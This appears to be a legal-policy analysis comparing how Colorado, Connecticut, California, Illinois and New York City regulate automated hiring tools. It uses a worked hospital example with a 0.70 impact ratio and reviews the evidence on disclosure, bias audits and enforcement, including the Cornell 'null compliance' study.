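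According to Staney, the rules also give an employer 15 days to answer a request for more information, 10 days to confirm a request for human review and 45 days to complete the review, and they prohibit AI from assisting in it.

The department also tried to restore a disclosure requirement that legislators had removed. The 2026 Act requires a description of the decision and of the tool's role, but it no longer mentions the principal reasons for a rejection. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), which explains the August draft, lists those reasons among what employers would have to disclose. The addition is sensible, because a description without the reasons would be of little use to a rejected applicant, but a company could challenge it as going beyond the statute.

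### The three laws duty by duty

The Connecticut column covers SB 5's rules on employment, except where it mentions state agencies.

| Duty or right | Colorado, 2024 Act | Colorado, 2026 Act | Connecticut, SB 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped | Never adopted |
| Risk-management programme | Deployers | Dropped | Never adopted |
| Impact assessment | At least yearly | Dropped | State agencies only |
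| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped | Never adopted |
| What the developer tells the deployer | Uses, risks, limits, training data, how it tested for bias | Uses, known risks and limits, training data | What the deployer needs for its notices |
| Notice before the decision | Purpose, nature of the decision, description of the system | That a tool is in use and how to learn more | Tool's name and purpose, data, sources, how it assesses people |
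| Explanation after a rejection | Principal reasons, system's role, data and sources | Decision and tool's role; tool's name and data on request | None |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes, but not scores | None |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable | None |
| Records | Impact assessments, for three years | Proof of compliance, for three years | None |
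| Contracts that shift liability for discrimination | No rule | Void | No rule |
| Use of the tool as a defence to discrimination | No rule | No defence | No defence |
| Chance to fix a violation before a lawsuit | A defence for companies that find and fix their own | Usually 60 days, until 2030 | At the attorney general's discretion, until the end of 2027 |
| Private lawsuits under the law | No | No | No |
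| Start of the duties to applicants | 30 June 2026, never enforced | 1 January 2027, enforcement on hold | 1 October 2027 |

Colorado dropped all the risk mandates (the first four rows), kept the individual rights in a weaker form, and added the rule on contracts. Connecticut imposed neither the risk mandates nor the individual rights on private employers.

Colorado's 2024 Act required checks on whether an AI system disadvantaged a whole group. The revised law no longer requires anyone to check for this, and its new rights depend on what happened to a particular applicant. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the revision moved the focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. This is true of the new rights, but group disadvantage is also an outcome, and the law has retreated from the risk mandates that addressed it.

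### Whether Connecticut gives workers less

Suppose both laws are fully in force and a ranking program has marked down the 58-year-old nurse's application. In Hartford, she knows before the decision the program's name, what data it uses, where the data comes from and roughly how it assesses her. SB 5 gives her nothing more after the rejection. In Denver, she may have seen only a link saying that the hospital uses such a program. After the rejection, she learns what part the program played, can see and correct the data it used, and can ask a person to look at her application again.

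Colorado therefore offers a rejected worker more than Connecticut does. She can correct an error in her record in Colorado, but she might never discover it in Connecticut, where the notice lists types of data and not the data themselves. Colorado's right to human review is weaker than it looks, because it depends on what is commercially reasonable and the 2026 Act doesn't require the hospital to keep the job open while she waits. Review could still change the result, which nothing in SB 5's employment sections could do directly.

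Connecticut's law is stronger in a few ways. Its advance notice goes to everyone the tool assesses, including people who are hired, while a Colorado worker who gets the job may never learn what data the employer used. SB 5 also expressly covers discipline and selection for training. Colorado's law covers access to employment, selection and pay, so it might not cover a written warning that doesn't affect a worker's job or wages. Connecticut's attorney general can also sue without first offering time to fix a violation.

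Neither state requires anyone to compare scores across age groups, so the two laws are equally weak on the point that matters most to the unions. A human reviewer in Denver might correct the result for this nurse without noticing that the program had also marked down the 60 other applicants over 50.

SB 5 is an advance on Connecticut's law before 2026, which didn't require employers to give these notices, but it is much weaker than Colorado's 2024 Act. Polis had signed the repeal of that Act 13 days before Lamont signed SB 5. The repeal doesn't fully justify the Connecticut legislature's choice, because its final vote was on 1 May, when the 2024 Act was still due to start in June. By then, though, Colorado's working group had already proposed replacing the Act.

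By late April, the Connecticut Senate had removed the last of the rights that SB 5's drafts gave rejected applicants. Three weeks later, Polis signed Colorado's replacement law, which gives rejected applicants similar rights. Its right to human review is broader than the one in SB 5's February draft, because applicants don't have to show that their data were wrong.

This weakens the argument that no stronger law could have passed, though it doesn't refute it. Colorado's businesses faced a stricter law with a start date, and they were probably willing to accept a few rights for rejected applicants to get rid of it. Connecticut's employers faced no such law, so its legislators had less to bargain with.

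## How California, Illinois and New York City regulate AI in hiring

Colorado repealed its risk mandates before enforcing any of them, but other places have stricter rules than SB 5. New York City requires employers to get an independent bias audit of their hiring software and publish a summary. Illinois bans AI that has discriminatory effects on workers. California has separate rules on discrimination and privacy, and the privacy rules include a risk mandate for some large employers.

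### A program that advances fewer women

Suppose a for-profit hospital group recruits nurses in California, Illinois, New York City, Colorado and Connecticut. Its ranking program screens 500 men and 500 women and passes 200 of the men and 140 of the women to a recruiter, and nobody reads the other 660 applications.

The selection rate is 40 per cent for men and 28 per cent for women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.70. By custom, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. This threshold comes from 1978 federal guidance on how employers select staff, which the California Civil Rights Council (2024) consulted when drafting its own rules. The ratio would have been 0.80 if the program had advanced 160 women instead of 140.

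The ratio doesn't reflect how many people applied. If men and women had the same chance of advancing, luck would produce a gap this wide less than once in 10,000 times. With only 25 men and 25 women, of whom 10 and 7 advanced, the ratio would still be 0.70, but luck would produce such a gap about half the time.

A large gap isn't automatically unlawful either. In a disparate impact case, the rejected applicant has to show that a particular practice caused the gap, and the employer can then defend the practice. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, New York State's law requires the practice to be related to the job and consistent with business necessity, and there must be no available alternative that would serve the same need with less discrimination. If the hospital's program deducts points for breaks in employment, the hospital would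 need evidence that nurses with such breaks do the job worse. It could still lose if a skills test would pick good nurses equally well and exclude fewer women.

### California's discrimination rules

California's rules on automated decisions in employment took effect on 1 October 2025. The state's Civil Rights Council, which writes regulations under California's main employment discrimination law, said in *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) that they clarify how existing law applies to AI. The rules cover employers with five or more employees, at least one of them in California, according to Manatt's *California Regulates AI In The Workplace*.

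California's main rule, set out in the Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated Decision Systems* (2025), bars an employer from using an automated system or selection criterion that discriminates on a protected basis, unless the employer has a valid defence. Mayer Brown's *California Adopts New Employment AI Regulations Effective October 1, 2025* (2025) confirms that this includes disparate impact. The rules cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. The hospital therefore couldn't avoid them by arguing that its recruiters gave the score little weight, though in Connecticut that argument could put a tool outside SB 5's scope.

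California's rules don't require testing for bias, but if a rejected woman sues, both evidence of testing and a lack of it are relevant to the case. A hospital that never compared men's and women's scores would have to explain why. SB 5's clause on testing is so similar that Connecticut's drafters probably borrowed it from California, although the Act no longer mentions a lack of testing.

California's rules also make it easier to sue the vendor. A company that screens applicants for an employer can count as the employer's agent, and the law treats an agent as an employer. Both would have to keep the relevant records, including the tool's inputs and outputs, for at least four years (Akin, *California Civil Rights Council Approves Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems*, 2025). In the example, a woman's lawyer needs the results of all 1,000 applicants to prove the gap,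 but SB 5 doesn't require a hospital to keep them.

A rejected applicant can complain to the state's Civil Rights Department and then sue for lost pay, emotional distress and, in serious cases, punitive damages. The rules do not require the hospital to tell her it used a program, so she might never know she had a case.

### California's privacy rules

The privacy rules partly fill that gap. They come from the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the California Consumer Privacy Act, a law that also protects job applicants and employees. The agency's board adopted the rules in July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. The duties on notices, opt-outs and access start on 1 January 2027.

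California's rules apply to far fewer employers than SB 5 does, because the state's privacy act covers only for-profit businesses above certain thresholds. Zweifel-Keegan puts the revenue threshold at about $28 million a year. Smaller companies are also covered if they handle the personal information of at least 100,000 people or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing that information. A dental practice with four staff would be exempt. Many American hospitals would also be exempt, regardless of size, because they are non-profit.

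The rules also apply only to tools that replace human judgement. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the tool's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reported that the agency had narrowed the definition after Governor Newsom urged caution and businesses complained that it would cover spreadsheets and calculators.

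In the example, the hospital group is covered because its program rejected 660 people without human involvement. It could avoid the rules by having recruiters read all 1,000 applications, which would take about 83 hours at five minutes each, compared with 28 hours for the 340 that the program passed on. But a recruiter who opens each application for ten seconds and accepts the program's answer wouldn't meet the test.

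An employer that remains covered must carry out a risk assessment under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026). It must record why it uses the tool, what personal information goes in, how the tool works, what harm it could do and what safeguards are in place, and then weigh the risks against the benefits. The regulations list unlawful discrimination among the harms, but they do not require a bias test or set a minimum ratio for the tool, so a careless employer could complete the assessment without discovering the 0.70 ratio.

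The employer must send the agency a summary of how many assessments it has done, but it doesn't have to publish them, and it must hand over the full documents only if the agency or the attorney general asks. An employer that began using its tool before 2026 has until 31 December 2027 to finish the first assessment, while an employer that adopts a new tool must do the assessment before using it. Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations* also gives the December 2027 deadline but applies it to processing after the rules took effect, which would allow a delay for new tools that the regulations do not.

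Before it collects an applicant's information, the hospital group must tell her how the program works, what kinds of information affect its output, what part people play in the decision and what rights she has. She can later request the program's output about her and an explanation of how the hospital group used it. An applicant in Connecticut would receive a similar notice in advance but could not demand her score.

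An employer can generally avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Littler's *California’s Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* explains that an employer also need not offer an opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess how well an applicant would do the job, provided that the tool meets certain conditions. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the tool must work for that purpose and must not discriminate unlawfully.

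That condition gives the 0.70 an effect it has nowhere else. If the program's deductions for career breaks turn out to be unjustified, the hospital group loses the exception and has to offer an opt-out or an appeal. It therefore has a reason to test the program, although the opt-out rules don't require it to. But the hospital group decides for itself whether it qualifies for the exception, and an applicant who was never offered an opt-out can't easily check that decision.

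Only the agency and the attorney general can enforce these duties. *CCPA/CPRA Compliance Requirements for 2026* puts the maximum penalty at $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if the violation was intentional.

### What California added in 2026

California's legislature has twice tried to add its own rules on AI at work. In October 2025, Newsom vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have required written notice to employees and job applicants, according to Ogletree Deakins. He objected that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reported. Seven months later, Lamont signed SB 5, which requires notices to employees and job applicants in Connecticut.

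Newsom signed the next version, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. It covers discipline and dismissal and takes effect on 1 July 2027. The official summaries of each version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), mention no notice to job applicants. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that employers may not discipline or dismiss anyone based on an automated system alone. If they rely mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate its output with other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The worker then receives a notice and can ask for a description of the data about her.

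In California, a warehouse that dismisses its slowest packers based on a computer's counts would have to check those counts. In Connecticut, it would at most have to give notice beforehand, and it might argue that SB 5's exemption for productivity monitoring removes even that requirement.

SB 947 became weaker in the legislature, much as SB 5 did. Early versions let workers sue for damages and obtain a copy of their last twelve months of data. In the final version, the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor enforces the law, the worker gets a description instead of a copy, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. California's business lobby still opposed it. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), the business group CalChamber argued that the bill's broad or undefined terms would make compliance difficult.

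Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, counted nine union-backed AI bills, of which Newsom signed seven and vetoed two that concerned health care workers. None of the workplace measures listed by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sets rules for screening applicants, though one of them, SB 951, directs the state's employment department to study how AI affects hiring. AB 1883 bans employers from using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions. In the same session, California also created a framework for independent AI audits, which WilmerHale compares to those of Connecticut and Virginia.

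### Illinois: a ban on discriminatory effects

Illinois put its rules into its civil rights law through HB 3773, which legislators passed in 2024 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Seeks Public Comment*, employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and they may not use zip codes (American postcodes) as a proxy for such a group. Because many American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, a program that prefers applicants from certain areas can exclude Black applicants without any data on race.

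HB 3773 covers nearly the same decisions as SB 5, from hiring and promotion to discipline and discharge, but also includes recruitment. Its definition of AI is narrower in one respect, because it covers only a system that "infers, from the input it receives," how to generate its outputs (quoted in Gage, Evans and colleagues, *Illinois Proposes Rules on AI in Employment State Law*, 2026). An online form that rejects everyone without a nursing licence infers nothing, so it probably falls outside HB 3773, though it appears to qualify under SB 5. HB 3773 would cover the hospital group's ranking program if the program learned its scoring from past hires.

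HB 3773 doesn't mention business necessity, but a gap in selection rates probably wouldn't be enough on its own to break the law. The statute bans the effect of "discrimination", and the usual meaning of that word would let the hospital group defend a criterion that predicts good nursing. The text also refers to discrimination against "employees", which a defendant might argue excludes applicants, but that reading would make the law's references to recruitment and hiring almost useless.

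Employers must also give notice that they are using AI for these decisions. HB 3773 leaves the contents of the notice to the Illinois Department of Human Rights, which announced proposed rules in May 2026 on its page *Artificial Intelligence in Employment (Public Act 103-0804)* (2026). Under the proposal, the notice would have covered how the employer used the technology and what kinds of data it considered, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Connecticut's notice has roughly the same contents.

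The department then withdrew the proposal. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) reported on 8 June that the department had cancelled the hearing scheduled for 10 June, and that employers still had to give notice, although it was unclear what the notice must contain. Until final rules exist, the hospital group would be wise to follow the withdrawn version, since the department is unlikely to punish an employer for giving the notice it had proposed.

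In Illinois, failing to give notice is itself a civil rights violation, as it would have been under SB 5's drafts. A nurse in Chicago who received no notice can therefore file a charge with the department and may eventually go to court, which a nurse in Hartford cannot do. If she lost nothing except the notice, she will struggle to prove much in damages. The right to bring a claim matters more when she also has a discrimination claim and can bring the two together.

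### New York City: an audit that anyone can read

Of these laws, only New York City's Local Law 144 would require the hospital group to calculate the 0.70. The council passed it in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to amend the administrative code*, the enacted text, bars employers from using an automated employment tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results on its website.

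The city's rules set out the calculation. The auditor works out the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the group with the highest. The summary for the hospital group would look like this, with similar rows for race and ethnicity:

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
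| Women | 500 | 140 | 28% | 0.70 |

The auditor must also calculate ratios for groups that combine sex with race and ethnicity. If the program advanced 45 per cent of white men, the highest rate of any combined group, and 18 per cent of Black women, the ratio for Black women would be 0.40. Separate figures for sex and race could hide this gap. If a tool gives scores without selecting anyone, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

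The auditor would not have to check for bias by age or disability, because Local Law 144 takes its categories from a federal form on which employers report the sex, race and ethnicity of their staff. A program that marked down every nurse over 50 could still show a ratio of 1.00 in every row. The audit also doesn't measure whether the tool's scores predict good work, which the hospital would need to know if it had to justify the gap.

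Local Law 144 does not set a failing ratio. According to JD Supra's article, guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection states that employers do not have to act on the results. The hospital group could publish its ratio of 0.70 and keep using the program. The law relies on embarrassment and on other laws to pressure employers to act. The hospital's lawyers will know that the published figure would be useful to a woman suing under the state or city discrimination laws.

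Local Law 144 also requires employers to give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The notice must identify the job qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess and let candidates request an alternative process or an accommodation, though the city's rules don't require employers to offer an alternative process. A standing notice on the employer's careers page is enough, so the ten days need not delay anyone's application. If the employer doesn't explain on its website what data the tool collects, where the data comes from and how long the employer keeps it, a candidate can request this information in writing.

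New York City's law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion, and this definition is the main way for employers to avoid the law. The city's rules define the test narrowly. A tool meets it only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors. The hospital group relied on the score alone to reject 660 people, so the law applies. It would not apply if the group's recruiters read every application and gave the score the same weight as an interview. Mintz also points out that SB 5 covers a broader range of decisions than the city's law, which does not cover discipline or dismissal.

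The city can impose a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and each other violation on the same day, and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool and each missing notice is a separate violation. Using an unaudited tool for 30 days could cost up to $44,000. Local Law 144 doesn't expressly let candidates sue over these duties, but it preserves any rights they have under other laws.

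In 2026 the New York City Council added Local Law 25, *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report*, which orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. The law doesn't change what employers must audit or disclose.

### The same result in five places

The table assumes that all the duties have started and that Colorado is free to enforce its law. The last row gives the maximum civil penalty for each missing notice.

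| | Connecticut | Colorado | California | Illinois | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell all 1,000 applicants beforehand | Tool's name, purpose, data, sources and method | That a tool is in use and how to learn more | How the tool works; rights to access and, where they apply, to opt out or appeal | That the employer uses AI | That a tool is in use and what qualifications it assesses |
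| Tell the 660 who were rejected | Nothing | Decision and tool's role; more on request | Output and how the hospital used it, on request | Nothing | Data, sources and retention policy, on request |
| Test | Nothing | Nothing | Risk assessment, with no set bias test | Nothing | Yearly independent bias audit |
| Publish | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Audit summary, with the 0.70 |
| Offer human review | No | If commercially reasonable | An appeal, an opt-out or a valid exception | No | No |
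| Who can act on a missing notice | Attorney general | Attorney general | Privacy agency or attorney general | Human rights department or the applicant | City |
| Penalty for a missing notice | $5,000 | $20,000 | $2,663, or $7,988 if intentional | No fixed amount; damages | $500 on the first day, then up to $1,500 |

The Connecticut figure comes from FordHarrison's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Transparency Requirements for Employers* (2026), which adds that breaking a court order can cost $25,000 per violation. The Colorado figure is the general maximum under the state's consumer protection law. If each missing notice counted as a separate violation, the hospital group could owe up to $5 million in Connecticut and $20 million in Colorado for its 1,000 applicants, but only $500,000 in New York City if it missed them all on one day. A court would probably impose far less than these maximums on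 an employer that had made an honest mistake.

Connecticut's failed SB 435 would have made the hospital group stop using the program simply because the ratio is 0.70, but no law in the table does so. In all five places, the pressure to change the program comes mainly from discrimination law, which lets a rejected woman bring her own claim. California and Illinois have rules that expressly apply that law to a tool's effects, while in Connecticut she would have to rely on older law.

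Laws in New York City and Illinois give critics of SB 5 better evidence than Colorado's repealed law did that a legislature could adopt stricter rules for employers in practice. New York City has required bias audits for more than three years, and Illinois has enacted the ban on discriminatory effects that Connecticut's Senate removed. But Connecticut requires more detailed advance notice than Illinois, Colorado or New York City, and its requirement covers employers that California's privacy rules exempt because they are small or non-profit, or because a recruiter reviews each decision.

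### One compliance programme for all of them

The hospital group could satisfy all five sets of rules with one set of procedures that followed the strictest version of each duty. It would start with one notice on the application page. The contents Connecticut requires would make up most of the text. For New York City, the group would add the qualifications that the program assesses and how long the data is kept. For California and Colorado, it would add an explanation of applicants' rights. It would post the notice at least ten business days before using the program and show it before anyone entered personal information. The notice would almost certainly also meet Illinois's requirements.

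Before using the program, the group would complete California's risk assessment and commission New York City's audit. Doing both together would make sense because the audit supplies evidence that the assessment lacks. The auditor could also test for bias by age and disability, which New York City doesn't require, though every state's discrimination law covers both traits. The group would also have to remove zip codes from the program's scoring, or at least make sure they didn't serve as a proxy for race.

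After the decision, the group would send each of the 660 rejected applicants the explanation that Colorado requires within 30 days. Reviewers with the authority to overrule the program could handle both Colorado's requests for reconsideration and California's appeals, as long as they followed Colorado's rule against using AI in these reviews. The group would keep every record for the four years California requires, which would also meet Colorado's three-year rule.

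That is a lot of work, and it would burden a small employer more than a hospital group. But none of these duties requires something that another forbids, so NetChoice's complaint that state AI laws "directly conflict" does not hold for these hiring rules. Moore & Van Allen also treats them as variations on shared ideas.

The closest thing to a conflict is between closing the gap and treating applicants equally. The federal Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the results of employment tests, or use different pass marks, because of sex or race. The hospital group therefore can't use the quickest way to raise the ratio from 0.70 to 0.80, which would be to add points to every woman's score until 20 more women advanced. It has to find out what causes the gap and change that for everyone, for example by no longer deducting points for career breaks. This is slower and may not close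 the gap completely, but it complies with all the laws.

An auditor testing for bias without knowing applicants' race might estimate it from their surnames and addresses, a common statistical method. Illinois's HB 3773 bans using zip codes as a proxy, which could be read to cover this, although the ban is plainly meant to prevent discrimination rather than testing for it. Asking applicants to report their race voluntarily avoids the problem, and New York City's guidance rules out estimated data in any case.

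The hospital group also could not use the privilege that protected the bias tests in *Mobley v. Workday* to keep New York City's audit summary confidential. It could publish the ratio and commission a separate, privileged study of why the gap exists.

A summary published in New York can also help applicants elsewhere. If the group uses the same program in Hartford, a rejected nurse there can read the summary online, match the program's name to the one in her SB 5 notice, and learn that the program advanced women at 70 per cent of the rate for men. The figure might not describe Connecticut's applicants, but it would give her a reason to file a complaint and ask for the hospital's data.

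## Whether disclosure changes what employers do

SB 5 is based on the idea that employers will behave better if they have to tell people about their software. The longest available test of that idea is New York City's record since 2023. The public can look up an employer's audit there only if the employer has published it, and few employers have published anything. New York State has asked employers about AI's role in layoffs since 2025, as Connecticut now does.

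### What students found on 391 websites

In October and November 2023, a few months after New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the bias audits and notices that the law requires. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that of the 391 employers in the study, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

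The students acted as determined job seekers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, and saved anything that might count. The researchers then discarded what didn't count and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed, which turned up two more audits.

The sample came mostly from employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The researchers also added employers they already knew had posted audits, which probably raised the share. But the students didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers emailed to applicants, as the law allows.

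In the audits that employers did post, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.80, the customary warning threshold. But auditors interviewed for a companion study, which Wright and colleagues cite, thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.80. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.80 for two groups. The researchers can't prove that employers were hiding bad results, but the published ratios are what one would expect if they were.

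Later counts included only a few more. A crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies that had posted audits, but two had since removed them, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

A good ratio is also weaker evidence than it looks. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may also leave out data from certain periods if the report discloses this. A Stanford study found that tools can pass a bias audit and still discriminate by race and role, as Dunham reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026).

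For example, suppose a program screens equal numbers of white and Black applicants for nursing jobs, and the same numbers for porters' jobs. It advances 40 per cent of white applicants for both jobs, but 20 per cent of Black applicants for nursing and 60 per cent for portering. The ratio of Black to white selection rates is 1.00 if an audit pools the two jobs, but 0.50 for nursing alone.

### Why an empty website proves so little

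Wright and colleagues warn against reading the 391 searches as evidence that 95 per cent of employers broke the law. Their reason matters more for Connecticut than the count does.

Suppose two hospitals in Manhattan use the same ranking program. One rejects everyone below the top 40 without reading their applications, so Local Law 144 covers its program, while the other isn't covered because it gives the rank the same weight as an interview. If neither posts an audit, only the first has broken the law, but applicants can't see that difference on the hospitals' websites. Each hospital decides for itself whether the law covers its program, and the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge that decision.

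Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The term describes only what the public knows about an employer's compliance. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool is exempt. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it keeps private or has posted where nobody can find it. If a notice is missing, the employer may simply be sending it by email or post.

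Twenty-six employers answered the researchers' emails, and 23 of them said that the law didn't apply to them. This could mean that few employers let software dominate their decisions, or that many were interpreting the law in their own favor. Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who has written about hiring software, told Columbia News Service that companies avoid the law by claiming some human involvement. But the rules can cover a tool even when a person makes the final choice. Researchers can't tell from a missing disclosure whether an employer misunderstood the rules or exploited them.

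Employers also have a reason not to disclose. A poor ratio can help anyone who sues them, and the city law gives them no protection in exchange for publishing it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for a violation that continues all year at $547,500. If an employer thought it had a 1 in 100 chance of being caught in a given year, the expected penalty would be $5,475, far less than the cost of defending a lawsuit.

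Their main remedy is to define covered tools by what they do. A tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking would be covered no matter how much weight the employer said it gave the result. They also propose that employers file audits in one public place so researchers could track the results over time.

### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The department relied on complaints and received only two in that period, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's article on the audit.

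One reason may be that complaining was difficult. When the auditors called the city's 311 helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring tools, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

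The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. According to DLA Piper, the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

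The 17 are potential violations, and several may belong to one company, so they don't show that half of the 32 companies broke the law. The department took the companies' names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with posted audits, so every company it checked had published something. The review therefore couldn't detect an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing, which is the case that worried Wright and colleagues.

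In its response, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. The first claim is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints and rarely receives them has little evidence either way. The department accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the possible violations the auditors had found. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to look for violations on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report that it has that power and has rarely used it.

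The city may now take a different approach. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became the department's commissioner early in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and lists algorithmic decisions among his priorities. Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), an October report on a council hearing. More investigators would help enforce Local Law 144 only if they looked beyond the companies that publish audits. Much of the work that WilmerHale describes concerns prices and subscriptions, so investigators will have to divide their time between those and hiring software.

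### Whether Connecticut leaves the same gap

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes SB 5's framework as derived from laws such as Local Law 144. SB 5's definition starts out close to the one that Wright and colleagues recommend, but it also requires the tool's output to be a substantial factor in the decision. SB 5 has inherited the main weakness of those earlier laws, because the employer judges first, and usually alone, whether that requirement is met.

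An applicant in Hartford for a hospital job who receives no notice can't tell whether the hospital used no program, used one that didn't "meaningfully" alter the outcome, or ignored the Act. The attorney general can't initially tell either, because employers don't have to register their tools or tell anyone that they consider one exempt.

| | New York City, Local Law 144 | Connecticut, SB 5 |
|---|---|---|
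| Who first decides whether the law covers the tool | Employer | Employer |
| How much the output must count | More than any other factor, or enough to overrule them | Enough to "meaningfully" alter the outcome |
| What outsiders can look up | Audit summary on the employer's website | Nothing that the Act requires employers to publish |
| What the employer risks by complying | Publishing a poor ratio | Telling applicants that a program assesses them |
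| Duties for the vendor | None | Information for the employer's notices |

The gap is probably narrower in Connecticut. A hospital that gives a program's score the same weight as an interview is outside New York City's law, but in Connecticut it would struggle to argue that the score never altered an outcome. Connecticut employers also have less reason to avoid disclosure, because the notice contains no test results that a rejected applicant's lawyer could use.

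SB 5's duties for vendors could also help the state find employers that don't give notice. Local Law 144 binds only employers and employment agencies, so the city has to find them one at a time. In Connecticut, the attorney general could ask a vendor which employers in the state use its ranking program, then check whether each of them gives notice. An employer that didn't would have to explain why others treat the same tool as covered.

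Connecticut will be harder to study, though. Employers can put the notice inside the application form or send it to each applicant, so students repeating the Cornell search would have to start hundreds of job applications. They would find even less about promotions and dismissals, because only the affected worker receives the notice. Unions could fill part of that gap by collecting notices from their members.

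Enforcement that depends on complaints is likely to work badly in Connecticut too, since people rarely complain about a notice they didn't know they were owed. Cunningham and Witt say that in New York City, structured reviews often catch what individual complaints miss. Colorado's presumption that a score influenced the decision would make such reviews easier, but Connecticut has no equivalent.

### More than 160 layoff notices without a yes

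Since March 2025, the form that employers file with New York State before a mass layoff or plant closure has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. Ticking it may embarrass an employer, which must then name the technology. Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) reported that New York was the first state to ask this, after Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the change in January 2025.

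In roughly the first year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none cited AI or automation as a cause, according to the National Law Review. If technology had contributed to layoffs at 2 per cent of such companies and all of them had answered accurately, there would be about a 4 per cent chance that none of 160 companies would report it. So either technology played a part in very few of these layoffs, or some employers failed to report it.

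Employers cited AI for 21 per cent of the job cuts announced nationwide so far in 2026, according to Challenger, Gray and Christmas. This makes the second explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it. The figure counts jobs rather than companies, so a few very large employers could account for much of the total, and most of New York's notices date from before this year's sharp rise.

A company may sound efficient when it tells investors that AI is replacing routine work, but telling the state that AI is replacing people may damage its reputation. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*, a summary of a WIRED report, mentions that risk. It adds that companies can take decades to reorganise around a new technology, so even an honest manager may not know whether the technology caused a particular layoff.

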